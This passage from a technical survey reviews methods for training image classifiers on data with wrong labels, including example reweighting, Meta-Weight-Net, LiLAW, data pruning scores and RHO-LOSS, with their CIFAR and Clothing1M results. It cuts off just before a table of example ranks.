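A flipped example with a weight of 0.01 has little effect on the model at first. But once the model fits the clean examples, their gradients shrink to almost nothing, and the flipped example's small weighted gradient keeps changing the parameters until the model fits the flipped label too. The weight changes how long this takes but not where training ends, unless it is exactly zero.

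Zhai and colleagues checked the linear result on six MNIST images, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, importance weighting and a method that raises the weight of the worst-fitted group all reached the same parameters. For linear classifiers with the logistic loss (cross-entropy with two classes), the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to the one with the widest margin between the classes. This direction is again the same for any positive weights.

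Penalizing distance from the starting parameters can change where training ends, but only if the penalty is strong enough to raise the training error noticeably. Zhai and colleagues consider this a drawback because they study data with correct labels and unequal groups. With flipped labels, higher training error is desirable, since a network that ignores the wrong labels has a training error of 40% when 40% of the labels are wrong.

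The theorem also assumes training without early stopping. In the example above, after 100 steps the model with a weight of 0.01 is almost as good as the one that drops the flipped example. A small positive weight therefore delays memorisation, and whether that is enough depends on when training stops. This is consistent with Ou and Zhang's long MNIST runs, in which networks trained with mean absolute error eventually overfitted.

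### Learning to reweight

To give flipped examples a weight of exactly zero, a method has to identify them, and the loss alone often can't distinguish them from hard clean examples. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, therefore use a small trusted set with correct labels. A trusted set can also train a separate model that scores examples, but their method uses it to set the weights directly. At each training step it does the following:

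1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch of trusted examples.
2. Make a trial update of the network with a variable weight εᵢ on each training example, starting from εᵢ = 0.
3. Compute the loss of the trial network on the trusted batch.
4. Compute how this loss would change if each εᵢ rose slightly.
5. Give a weight of zero to every example that would raise the trusted loss or leave it unchanged. Weight the others in proportion to how much they would lower it, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
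6. Discard the trial network and update the original one with these weights.

At εᵢ = 0 the trial network is the same as the current one, so only its slope with respect to εᵢ matters. Write gᵢ for the gradient of training example i and gᵛ for the average gradient of the trusted batch. Up to a constant factor, which the rescaling removes, the weight is

wᵢ = max(0, gᵛ · gᵢ)

An example gets a positive weight if a step that lowers its loss also lowers the loss on the clean set. For each layer of a simple network, the dot product of two examples' gradients is the similarity of their inputs to that layer times the similarity of their error signals.

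In a network with only the classes cat and dog, the earlier curled-up cat and mislabelled dog are both labelled "cat", and the network gives that label a probability of 0.05 for each image. The trusted batch contains one cat and one dog, and the network gives each correct label a probability of 0.7. At the last layer, the dot product of either training image's error signal with that of the trusted cat is +0.57, and with that of the trusted dog −0.57.

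| Image labelled "cat" | Similarity to the trusted cat | Similarity to the trusted dog | Average product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curled-up cat | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.06 | 1 |
| Mislabelled dog | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.23 | 0 |

Although the two losses are equal, the method keeps the cat and drops the dog because the network's features already place the curled-up cat closer to cats than to dogs. Otherwise, the cat would also get a weight of zero.

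Training takes about three times as long as usual, because each step needs extra passes through the network.

### Random weights did almost as well under uniform noise

Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR with 40% noise. With uniform noise, labels flip to any other class, and the trusted set has 1,000 images. With background noise, labels from every class flip to one "background" class, and the trusted set has ten images per class. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five random splits. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network a little further on the trusted set.

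| Method | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-10, background | CIFAR-100, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0% | 50.7% | 59.5% | 37.8% |
| Random weights | 86.1% | 58.0% | 69.5% | 36.6% |
| Ordinary training, fine-tuned | 78.7% | 54.5% | 82.8% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary training, stopped early and fine-tuned | – | – | 85.2% | 55.2% |
| Learning to reweight | 86.9% | 61.3% | 86.7% | 59.3% |

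The random weights come from a normal distribution with negative values set to zero, so about half of the examples in each batch get zero weight. They use no information about the labels, but under uniform noise on CIFAR-10 they raised accuracy by 18 points over ordinary training, compared with 19 points for the learned weights.

Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser. Random weights also change only the scale of the average gradient, so the correct label remains the most common one. They are uneven enough to make a batch of 100 examples about as noisy as an ordinary batch of 32. The added noise probably hinders memorisation, as a high constant learning rate did in Ou and Zhang's experiments.

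This benefit largely disappears under background noise, especially on CIFAR-100, where random weights did slightly worse than ordinary training. Most of the gain under background noise comes from having any clean images. Early stopping followed by fine-tuning on only 100 clean images reached 85.2% on CIFAR-10, 1.5 points below the learned weights, and trailed them by 4 points on CIFAR-100.

The method depends little on the size of the trusted set. On CIFAR-10 with background noise, using only 15 trusted images in total lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. Fine-tuning needed about 1,000 images to match the method. Ren and colleagues conclude that the trusted set works more like a regulariser than extra training data.

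### Meta-Weight-Net

Ren and colleagues' method computes every weight from scratch at each step, so the weights fluctuate a lot. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) instead learns a function from an example's loss to its weight. The function is a small network with one hidden layer of 100 units and an output between 0 and 1. Each step again makes a trial update to the classifier and measures the loss on the clean set, but the gradient now updates the weighting network. The classifier then makes its real update with the new weights.

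If most examples with a loss near 3 have gradients that oppose those of the trusted examples, the weighting network lowers the weight for that loss. The curve of weight against loss therefore adapts to the data. With uniform noise, the weight fell as the loss rose, as the small-loss rule assumes. With classes of very unequal size, the weight rose with the loss, which favours the rare classes. On Clothing1M, the weight rose and then fell as the loss increased, so examples of medium difficulty got the most weight.

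Meta-Weight-Net computes each example's weight from its loss alone. This makes the weights more stable, but the curled-up cat and the mislabelled dog get the same weight because they have the same loss.

Shu and colleagues used 1,000 trusted images and compared the methods under uniform noise and "flip" noise, which moves labels to two other classes. GLC, a 2018 method, estimates the transition matrix from the trusted images and uses it to correct the loss.

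| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Learning to reweight | GLC | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 68.1% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 53.1% | 82.2% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% flip | 70.8% | 85.7% | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 51.1% | 60.8% | 61.3% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 30.9% | 48.2% | 50.8% | 58.8% |
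| CIFAR-100, 40% flip | 43.0% | 51.0% | 62.2% | 58.6% |

Meta-Weight-Net did best under uniform noise, but at 40% flip noise GLC, which uses an estimated transition matrix, did better by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on CIFAR-100. When labels flip to only two classes, 1,000 clean images are presumably enough to estimate the main entries of the matrix, and GLC can then learn from the flipped examples instead of giving them less weight.

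The table has no row for random weights. Ren and colleagues' 86.1% with random weights on CIFAR-10 would be within about 3 points of Meta-Weight-Net's accuracy, though the training schedules differed.

Weighting can also reduce accuracy when the labels are clean. With the wide network that Shu and colleagues used for uniform noise, Learning to Reweight lowered accuracy by 3 points on clean CIFAR-10 and 7 on clean CIFAR-100. Meta-Weight-Net lowered it by only about 1 point on each.

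### Three phases of training

Both methods have proofs that training converges, but these proofs don't rule out a network that has also fitted the wrong labels. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed when the weights of flipped examples actually reach zero. They treat each weight as a number between 0 and 1 that starts at one half and carries over from step to step. With two classes, labels of +1 and −1, and the squared loss, the weight changes approximately as

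wᵢ ← wᵢ + αη · uᵢ Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) uⱼ

and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 moves back to the nearest limit. Here uᵢ is the prediction minus the label, the sum runs over the m trusted examples, α is the step size for the weights, and η is the learning rate of the network. K measures how similarly two images affect the network's parameters. The theorem assumes a very wide network, a small η, and an α large enough that αη doesn't shrink with it.

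The main assumption is that K is above some γ > 0 for any two images of the same class and below −γ for any two of different classes. Training then goes through three phases.

In the early phase the network predicts about 0 for everything, so uᵢ is about −yᵢ. Each trusted example raises the weights of clean examples and lowers those of flipped examples by at least about αηγ per step. With ten trusted examples, γ = 0.2 and αη = 0.05, each weight moves by at least about 0.1 per step, so clean weights reach 1 and flipped weights reach 0 within about five steps.

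In the filtering phase, the weights of the flipped examples stay at zero, so the network learns only from the clean examples. Its errors on the trusted set shrink, while its errors on the flipped examples grow because it becomes surer of their true classes.

The post-filtering phase begins when the trusted errors are about as small as the approximation errors in the analysis. Each weight update contains the trusted errors uⱼ as a factor, so the signal that kept the weights of flipped examples at zero fades, and the theorem no longer guarantees that they stay there. In an experiment on MNIST with two classes, these weights drifted slightly above zero late in training, which can lead to overfitting.

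As Zhang and colleagues themselves reply, the objection of Zhai and colleagues does not apply to the filtering phase, because their theorem requires every weight to stay positive in the limit. In the example with the three cats, the filtering phase corresponds to the row with a weight of 0, where the output for the new cat stays at 0.67. But the objection applies again if the weight becomes positive and stays there. Even at 0.01, the model moves towards the same end point as with equal weights. This suggests freezing the weights once the trusted loss levels off, or ending training soon after.

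The assumption about K is very strong. If it holds, the sum Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) yⱼ over the trusted examples has the sign of the true class for every image x. The trusted set alone would then classify the whole training set correctly, and one could find the flipped labels without any weighting. Zhang and colleagues show that the result still holds if K is shifted by a constant, provided the trusted errors nearly cancel. Their measurements support this weaker assumption on MNIST with two classes, a much easier case than CIFAR-100.

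### A cheaper method that keeps its signal

Zhang and colleagues used the theory to design feature-based reweighting, or FBR, which needs no trial update. It works as follows:

1. Take the output of the network's second-to-last layer as the features of each image, and subtract the average features of the trusted set.
2. Compute the similarity of each training image to every trusted image, and average it for each class.
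3. Subtract the second-highest class average from all the similarities, so that on average only the most similar class stays positive.
4. Multiply the similarities to trusted images with the same label by λ₊, and those to all other trusted images by −λ₋.
5. Add up the results, and move the weight by a multiple of the sum, staying between 0 and 1.

The published update subtracts the sum, which would lower the weights of clean examples, so the sign must be a mistake. The rule doesn't use the network's errors on the trusted set, so its signal doesn't weaken as the network fits that set.

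For c classes, Zhang and colleagues suggest defaults of λ₊ = 1 and λ₋ = 1/(c − 1), annealed (changed gradually) during training. At these defaults, and with equally many trusted images per class, the subtraction in step 3 cancels out, so the sum is proportional to the image's average similarity to the trusted images that share its label. A dog labelled "cat" would then gain weight whenever its features are more like a cat's than like the average image's, which is a problem when labels are flipped between similar classes. The subtraction has an effect only once annealing changes the ratio of the two coefficients.

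The table shows test accuracies for a 34-layer network with 2,000 trusted images. Zhang and colleagues report Meta-Weight-Net at both its best and last epochs.

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Meta-Weight-Net, best epoch | Meta-Weight-Net, last epoch | FBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 87.0% | 91.2% | 85.8% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 78.2% | 85.6% | 74.5% | 87.0% |
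| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 85.0% | 88.6% | 77.8% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 58.7% | 67.5% | 63.0% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 42.5% | 58.2% | 46.5% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 42.7% | 53.4% | 45.3% | 73.2% |

Meta-Weight-Net lost between 4 and 12 points after its best epoch, which is consistent with the objection about positive weights. Its weights come from a sigmoid, which never reaches zero, so flipped examples always have some influence on training. It also has the same feedback loop as small-loss selection, because memorising a flipped example raises its weight.

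FBR's largest lead is on CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise, where it scored 73.2%, against 61.7% for the best competing method in the main comparison. This is surprising because this noise moves labels between similar classes. Annealing may explain the lead, but Zhang and colleagues report no run that isolates its effect. Several competitors, such as Co-teaching, used no trusted images, and none of the comparisons includes fine-tuning on the 2,000 images, although fine-tuning did well in Ren and colleagues' background experiments. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, FBR was slightly behind the best competitor.

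### When the trusted set is noisy too

In many applications, even 1,000 correct labels are unavailable. Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, trained Meta-Weight-Net with a "trusted" set that had the same kind and rate of label noise as the training data. They changed only the loss on that set, from cross-entropy to mean absolute error, and still trained the classifier with cross-entropy.

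The change works because symmetric noise only scales the expected mean absolute error and adds a constant. On average, the gradient on the noisy set therefore points in the same direction as on a clean one, but it is smaller and varies more. Mean absolute error makes large classifiers slow to start learning, but this is not a problem here because the loss trains only the small weighting network.

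The argument fails under asymmetric noise. If the wrong labels all go to one class, they add a nonvanishing gradient towards that class. The table shows test accuracy under uniform noise and under noise that moves labels to two other classes.

| Dataset and noise | Clean trusted set | Noisy set, cross-entropy | Noisy set, mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 90.4% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
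| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 86.5% | 84.3% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% to two classes | 87.0% | 87.9% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 70.4% | 63.0% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 63.3% | 55.8% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% to two classes | 57.4% | 56.5% | 57.4% |

Under uniform noise, a noisy set with mean absolute error did as well as a clean set, as the theory predicts. With cross-entropy, the noisy set lost 7 to 8 points on CIFAR-100. Under asymmetric noise, the three versions differed by at most 2.5 points, and on CIFAR-10 the noisy set with cross-entropy did best. Clean labels seem to have contributed little in these experiments.

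Ghosh and Lan also measured how well the weights separate clean from flipped training examples. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels moved to two other classes, the weights learned from the noisy set with cross-entropy had an AUROC of 0.25. Random weights would score 0.5, so flipped examples tended to get higher weights than clean ones. The network still reached 90.7% test accuracy, slightly above the 90.3% reached with weights learned from a clean trusted set, which had an AUROC of 0.95.

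The 90.7% is 14 points above ordinary training, but such weights can't have produced that gain by suppressing flipped examples. Part of the gain may come from differences in set-up, because Ghosh and Lan copied the result for ordinary training from Shu and colleagues and trained their own networks with half the initial learning rate. As with random weights, higher accuracy doesn't show that a method has identified the wrong labels.

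### LiLAW: three parameters and a noisy validation set

Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, reduce the weighting function to three numbers, α, β and δ. Let s be the probability of the given label and M the highest probability of any class. The weight is

w = σ(αs − M) + σ(M − βs) + exp(−(δs − M)²/2)

where σ is the sigmoid function. The three terms are largest for easy, hard and moderate examples respectively. The numbers start at α = 10, β = 2 and δ = 6. After each training step, the method updates them on one batch from a validation set, which may contain wrong labels.

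This update freezes the network and changes the three numbers to reduce the weighted validation loss. Unlike the updates of the other methods in this section, it makes no trial step and doesn't measure whether the weights improve the network's predictions on the validation batch. Lowering the weights always reduces the weighted loss, so, as Moturu and colleagues show, α always falls and β always rises, whether the validation labels are right or wrong.

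At the starting values, the formula gives the mislabelled dog the highest weight of the three familiar images. But LiLAW's algorithm also passes the gradient through the weight, as Blurry Loss does. The last column shows the resulting pull on the scores for a two-class network, relative to plain cross-entropy.

| Image labelled "cat" | Probability of "cat" | Weight | Pull relative to cross-entropy |
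|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0.95 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| Curled-up cat | 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.65 |
| Mislabelled dog | 0.05 | 1.90 | 1.05 |

In effect, LiLAW favours examples of medium difficulty and gives the least extra emphasis to the flipped example, although the weights alone suggest the opposite. The differences are mild, and no example drops out because Moturu and colleagues designed the weights to stay strictly positive. The objection about long training therefore still applies.

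The main LiLAW experiments trained only the last two layers of an ImageNet-pretrained image network on CIFAR-100, for at most ten epochs with early stopping. A network tuned this way can memorise little, and it reached 75.2% accuracy with 50% symmetric noise even without LiLAW. LiLAW barely changed accuracy on clean data and raised it by 1.4 points at 50% noise, 3.2 at 80% and 2.7 at 90%. At 50% noise, using any one of the three terms alone lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points.

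Moturu and colleagues also trained all layers of an 18-layer network on ten sets of medical images. At 50% label noise, LiLAW raised accuracy on all ten. The gain was 20 points on images of kidney tissue, where accuracy with ordinary training had fallen to 31.8%, and 0.4 to 7.1 points on the other nine sets.

LiLAW adds little training time. On CIFAR-100, an epoch took about 3 minutes and 19 seconds with it and 3 minutes and 1 second without it, whereas learning to reweight roughly triples the training time. On Clothing1M, LiLAW reached 71.4% accuracy and Meta-Weight-Net 73.7%, but Meta-Weight-Net had 7,000 clean images to learn from.

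## Favouring high-loss examples, and two ways to repair it

Most of the methods described so far reduce the influence of high-loss examples, because many of them have wrong labels. Methods that aim to speed up training often concentrate on high-loss examples instead.

Favouring high-loss examples makes sense when the labels are correct, because well-fitted examples take as long to process as the others but hardly change the network. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) argues that most examples could be skipped after a few epochs without affecting the final network.

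Importance sampling, which the Active Bias experiments included, draws some examples more often and lowers their weight to compensate. Drawing examples in proportion to their gradient norm gives the least random variation between steps. Online batch selection draws a large batch, computes the loss of each example and trains only on those with the highest losses. Data pruning scores all examples once, before the main training run, and removes those with the lowest scores.

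### Scores for pruning a dataset

One pruning score is the number of times a network forgets an example. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* found that 31.3% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and 91.7% of those in MNIST were not forgotten in any of five runs. Removing the least forgotten images hardly changed test accuracy. Examples that the network never learns count as forgotten infinitely often, so they rank highest and stay in the dataset.

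In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) proposed scores that need only a few epochs of training. They showed that leaving one example out of a training step changes the progress on any other example by at most a constant times the gradient norm of the example left out. An example with a small gradient therefore can't matter much at that step, but one with a large gradient may not matter either, because large gradients can cancel each other.

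Their GraNd score is the average gradient norm over several random starts. The simpler EL2N score is the distance between the predicted probabilities and a target of 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class, also averaged over runs. With two classes it equals √2 · (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the given label. The ordinary cat at p = 0.95 therefore scores 0.07, the curled-up cat at 0.5 scores 0.71, and the mislabelled dog at 0.05 scores 1.34.

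Paul and colleagues removed the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest EL2N scores without losing accuracy. On CIFAR-100 they could remove a quarter, losing about one point of accuracy at most. They first reported that gradient norms also worked before any training, but a software bug had produced that result, and they withdrew it in the corrected paper.

They also noticed that the highest-scoring examples are not always useful. Leaving out a small number of them raised accuracy, and raised it more when some labels were wrong.

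### How often a sampler draws flipped examples

Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, worked out how a score determines the share of draws that go to flipped examples. Their sampler draws example i with probability

qᵢ = (sᵢ + ξ s̄) / ((1 + ξ) N s̄)

where sᵢ is the example's score, s̄ is the average score and N is the number of examples. The constant ξ, which they set to 0.1, gives every example some chance of selection. Let m be the average score of the flipped examples divided by the average score of the whole dataset. Adding up qᵢ over the flipped examples gives

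draws of flipped examples, relative to uniform sampling = (m + ξ)/(1 + ξ)

If m is 1, the sampler draws flipped examples as often as uniform sampling does. For the two scores that Horváth and colleagues propose, m was 0.44 and 0.69 on CIFAR-10 with 25% noise. The formula gives 0.54/1.1 = 0.49 and 0.79/1.1 = 0.72, so flipped examples receive about 12% and 18% of the draws instead of 25%. The shares they measured during training agreed with the formula to within 0.005.

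Scores based on the loss or the gradient raise m above 1. In the hardest test, Horváth and colleagues flipped the labels of the 25% of images with the largest gradients under a network trained on clean data. Sampling by gradient norm then drew flipped examples 83% of the time, and all three runs ended at 10% test accuracy, no better than guessing.

The formula gives how often flipped examples are drawn, not how much they affect training, because the compensating weights keep their average influence the same. With uniform flips, gradient-norm sampling drew flipped examples 5.9 times as often as uniform sampling at 10% noise and 2.5 times as often at 25%. It still reached 89.3% and 86.0% accuracy, compared with 87.8% and 77.7% for uniform sampling, and it fitted fewer than 5% of the wrong labels. The runs that ended at 10% accuracy had diverged, so memorisation doesn't explain their failure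 either.

### Keeping the top quarter

Pruning has no weights to compensate for favouring high-loss examples, so the harm is more direct. Horváth and colleagues flipped 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels uniformly, kept a quarter of the images and trained on them for four times as many epochs. A random quarter gave 81.8% test accuracy, and the quarter with the highest EL2N scores gave 27.5%. When they instead flipped 25% of the labels, choosing the images with the largest gradients, random selection gave 74.7% and EL2N gave 9.4%, and 87% of the labels that EL2N kept were wrong.

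At 10% noise, wrong labels are probably not the only cause. There are only 5,000 of them, so they can make up at most 40% of the 12,500 images kept. They displace some clean images, and the clean images that remain are among the hardest in the dataset. Keeping only hard images lowers accuracy even when the labels are correct. On clean CIFAR-10, *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.7% accuracy from training on the fifth of images with the highest EL2N scores and 38.7% from the top tenth, while random subsets of the same sizes gave 88.3% and 83.7%.

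Horváth and colleagues also proved that if a score's AUROC as a detector of flipped labels is high enough, keeping the highest-scoring examples can't produce a cleaner subset than random choice. Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 images are flipped and a rule keeps the 2,500 images with the highest scores. If only 25% of the kept images were flipped, as under random choice, the rule would keep 1,875 clean images and leave out 1,875 flipped ones. Each of those clean images would score higher than each of those flipped ones, so about 3.5 million of the 18.75 million clean-flipped pairs, or 18.75%, would be wrongly ordered. A score with an AUROC above 0.8125 has fewer wrongly ordered pairs than that, so more than 25% of the images kept must be flipped.

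If a rule keeps the share α of examples with the highest loss, and the loss detects wrong labels with an AUROC above 1 − α(1 − α), the rule keeps wrong labels at a higher rate than random selection would. This threshold doesn't depend on the noise rate. In the hardest test, the loss of a single small network had an AUROC of 0.93, and the average loss of three networks had 0.98. Because the rule keeps high-loss examples, a score that detects wrong labels better is worse for choosing what to keep.

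### Reversing the ranking

If high scores indicate wrong labels, one could remove the highest-scoring examples. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, tested this with 30% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, MNIST and a synthetic ten-class dataset. They averaged the EL2N and forgetting scores over ten networks, removed more and more of the training set, and trained three new networks at each step.

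With clean labels, using the scores to remove about 40% of CIFAR-10 or 90% of MNIST caused almost no loss of accuracy. At that level on CIFAR-10, the scores beat random removal by only about two points, and they did worse than random removal when very little data remained. With noisy labels, removing the lowest-scoring examples first made accuracy collapse. Removing the highest-scoring examples first raised accuracy at the start, because it removed the flipped examples first. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, reversed EL2N came close to an ideal ranking that removes all flipped examples first and then clean ones at random.

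Reversing the ranking amounts to the small-loss rule, so it also discards hard clean examples. Horváth and colleagues' results suggest that this matters when little data remains. They kept the quarter of CIFAR-10 with the highest area under the margin (AUM), which contains mostly easy examples, and got 82.9% accuracy at 10% uniform noise. The ideal ranking would keep a random quarter of the clean images. A random quarter of the dataset with correct labels gave 87.8%, about five points more.

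Selection by forgetting score collapsed in Freese and Theunissen's experiments but not in those of Horváth and colleagues. Horváth and colleagues found that keeping the quarter of examples forgotten most often roughly matched random selection on CIFAR-10 and beat it by 10 points on CIFAR-100 with 25% noise. The difference may come from how each study scores mislabelled examples that the network never learns. Freese and Theunissen give them an infinite score, which keeps them in the dataset, while a plain count of forgetting events gives them zero, so they are removed.

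### DUAL: difficulty times uncertainty

Cho and colleagues' score, called DUAL, multiplies difficulty by uncertainty. Over a window of ten epochs, it takes the average probability p̄ of the given label and the standard deviation of that probability, and computes

(1 − p̄) × standard deviation

It then averages the result over all windows and keeps the examples with the highest scores. FOCI also uses the variance but multiplies it by p, which favours easy examples. Cho and colleagues use the factor 1 − p̄ instead because they score examples early in training. At that stage, uncertainty alone favours fairly easy images, which the network is just learning, and this factor shifts the choice towards images that will become uncertain later.

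A flipped example has a low p̄, so it gets a low score only if its standard deviation is very small. With the made-up histories from the FOCI section, the curled-up cat scores 0.15, the mislabelled dog about 0.01 and the ordinary cat 0.001. DUAL would therefore remove the ordinary cat before the dog. It removes flipped examples first only while the probabilities of most clean examples still fluctuate, as they do early in training. If the network memorises the dog's label halfway through a window, the dog's score rises above the curled-up cat's.

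Cho and colleagues therefore stop the scoring run early, after 50 epochs when labels are noisy. When DUAL removed a tenth of CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, nearly all the removed examples had flipped labels. Training on the remaining data beat training on the full noisy dataset until DUAL had removed 70% of the examples.

When DUAL removes most of the data, it keeps too few easy images. Cho and colleagues then draw examples at random, with probabilities that depend on both the DUAL score and p̄. The favoured value of p̄ comes from a Beta distribution with mean

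1 − (1 − μ)(1 − rᶜ)

where r is the share of data removed, μ is the average probability of the highest-scoring example and c is a setting. With μ = 0.3 and c = 4, the mean is 0.34 at r = 0.5 and 0.76 at r = 0.9, so stronger pruning brings in easier images.

On clean CIFAR-10 with 90% of the images removed, DUAL alone gave 55.0% accuracy and EL2N alone gave 38.7%. Adding the random draws raised these to 87.1% and 87.0%. At that level of pruning, the mix of easy and hard images mattered far more than the choice of score.

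*Beyond Loss Values* (2026) also uses an example's history. For methods that prune repeatedly during training, it replaces the example's current loss with its loss trajectory.

### RHO-LOSS: subtracting the loss of a held-out model

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, keep the high-loss idea but correct the loss with a second model. Their method, RHO-LOSS, sets aside a holdout set and looks for the training example that would most improve predictions on it. Training on each candidate and measuring the result would take far too long, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. If D is the data seen so far, the log-probability of the holdout labels after adding an example (x, y) is

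log p(holdout labels | D) + log p(y | x, D, holdout set) − log p(y | x, D)

The first term is the same for every candidate. The other two are losses with their signs reversed, so the best candidate has the largest value of

loss of a model trained on D − loss of a model trained on D and the holdout set

An example therefore helps to predict the holdout labels exactly as much as the holdout labels help to predict the example.

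Mindermann and colleagues make three approximations. They use ordinary networks instead of exact Bayesian inference, train the second model only on the holdout set, and make it much smaller than the main network. On a version of MNIST with 10% noise, they compared the rankings with those from a computationally demanding, nearly exact procedure. The rank correlation was about 0.75 after the first approximation, 0.63 after the second and 0.51 after the third.

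Before training, the method stores the holdout model's loss on every training example. At each step it does the following:

1. Draw a batch of 320 examples at random.
2. Compute the main network's loss on each one.
3. Subtract the stored holdout loss.
4. Train on the 32 examples with the largest differences.

The table shows the scores of four images labelled "cat", with made-up probabilities.

| Image | Probability of "cat", main network | Probability of "cat", holdout model | Score |
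|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Curled-up cat | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 |
| Dog, not memorised | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Dog, memorised | 0.95 | 0.05 | −2.94 |

The holdout model never trained on the dog image, so it can't have memorised the wrong label. If the main network memorises that label, the image's score falls and it is less likely to be selected again, whereas under the small-loss rule, memorising a flipped example makes it more likely to be selected. But if the holdout model also fails to recognise the curled-up cat, that image scores 0 as well, so RHO-LOSS can still pass over hard clean examples.

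Keeping the holdout model fixed matters for this effect. On CIFAR-10 with 20% flips, updating it on the selected data led the method to select more flipped examples, and final accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.1%.

#### Results with noisy labels

With 10% of the labels flipped, a batch of 320 contains about 32 flipped examples. If all of them have higher losses than the clean ones, the 32 examples with the highest loss will be almost all flipped. The workshop version of the paper, *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues, 2021), found that high-loss selections consisted overwhelmingly of flipped examples on three datasets. In the 2022 experiments, selection by loss or gradient norm picked far more flipped examples than the roughly 10% expected from random selection, while RHO-LOSS favoured clean ones, even with a small holdout model.

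The table gives final test accuracy. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset with ten classes, and the first three datasets have 10% uniform label noise.

| Dataset | Highest loss | Largest gradient | Lowest holdout loss | Random | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28% | 23% | 62% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4% | 4% | 43% | 50% | 60% |
| CINIC-10 | 16% | 16% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| Clothing1M | 65% | 64% | 48% | 70% | 72% |

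Choosing examples with the lowest holdout loss avoids many wrong labels, but it did worse than random selection on every dataset because it keeps picking easy images the network has already learned.

Selection alone probably does not explain all of RHO-LOSS's gains on CIFAR. Every method trained on half of the training set, but RHO-LOSS also learned from the other half through its holdout model. Mindermann and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on clean labels, training a holdout model on each half of the training set for use on the other half. RHO-LOSS then beat random selection by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100, compared with about 4 and 7 points in the main clean-label experiments.

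This problem doesn't apply to Clothing1M, where the holdout model trained on a tenth of the data that random selection used. RHO-LOSS reached 72% accuracy, against 70% for random selection, although the holdout model reached only 62.2%. Averaged over five architectures, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer training steps to match the best accuracy of random selection.

The saving in computation is smaller. Computing a loss takes about a third of the computation of training on an example, so a step that scores 320 examples and trains on 32 takes about as much computation as 4.3 ordinary steps. Mindermann and colleagues report 2.7 times less computation for one network, with the holdout model included. *No Train No Gain* (2023), which re-tested the method on language models, lists three sources of extra computation: training the holdout model, scoring the whole training set with it, and computing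 the losses for each selection. Several training runs can share the first two.

The holdout labels can also be wrong, as they are in Clothing1M. In the ten-class example with 40% noise, a holdout model that has learned only the label frequencies for each class has a loss of about 0.5 on clean examples and 3.1 on flipped ones under symmetric noise. An untrained main network has a loss of 2.3 on every example, so the scores are 1.8 for clean examples and −0.8 for flipped ones. Under pair noise, the holdout model learns the systematic errors too. Its loss on flipped examples is only 0.9, so their score is 1.4 and most of the separation disappears. RHO-LOSS nevertheless did well when Mindermann and colleagues flipped half of the labels in four easily confused MNIST classes.

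Horváth and colleagues used the RHO-LOSS score in their own sampler, with compensating weights, and got lower accuracy than with uniform sampling, even on clean data. Results varied by 18 to 46 points between runs in most settings. The published RHO-LOSS method selects the highest-scoring examples in each batch without compensating weights, so this result is not direct evidence against it.

### Disagreement about how hard an example is

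RHO-LOSS compares the main network with a model trained on other data. Horváth and colleagues instead compare three small proxy networks with different architectures, trained for only 20 epochs on the same noisy data. They ranked all examples by loss within each network, from near 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest.

A flipped label contradicts the patterns that every proxy learns in its first epochs, so all of them rank the example near the top. A hard clean image usually lies close to the boundary between two classes. The boundary's position depends on the random initialisation, the order of the data and the architecture, so the image may be easy for one proxy and hard for another.

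This suggests two scores. Rank disagreement, which the paper calls DR-IS, is the variance of an example's ranks across the proxies. Total rank variance, or TRV, is ρ̄(1 − ρ̄), where ρ̄ is the example's average rank. TRV is highest for examples of medium difficulty. When a rule keeps a quarter of the dataset, the cut-offs are about 0.02 for disagreement and 0.24 for TRV. The table shows made-up ranks for four images.

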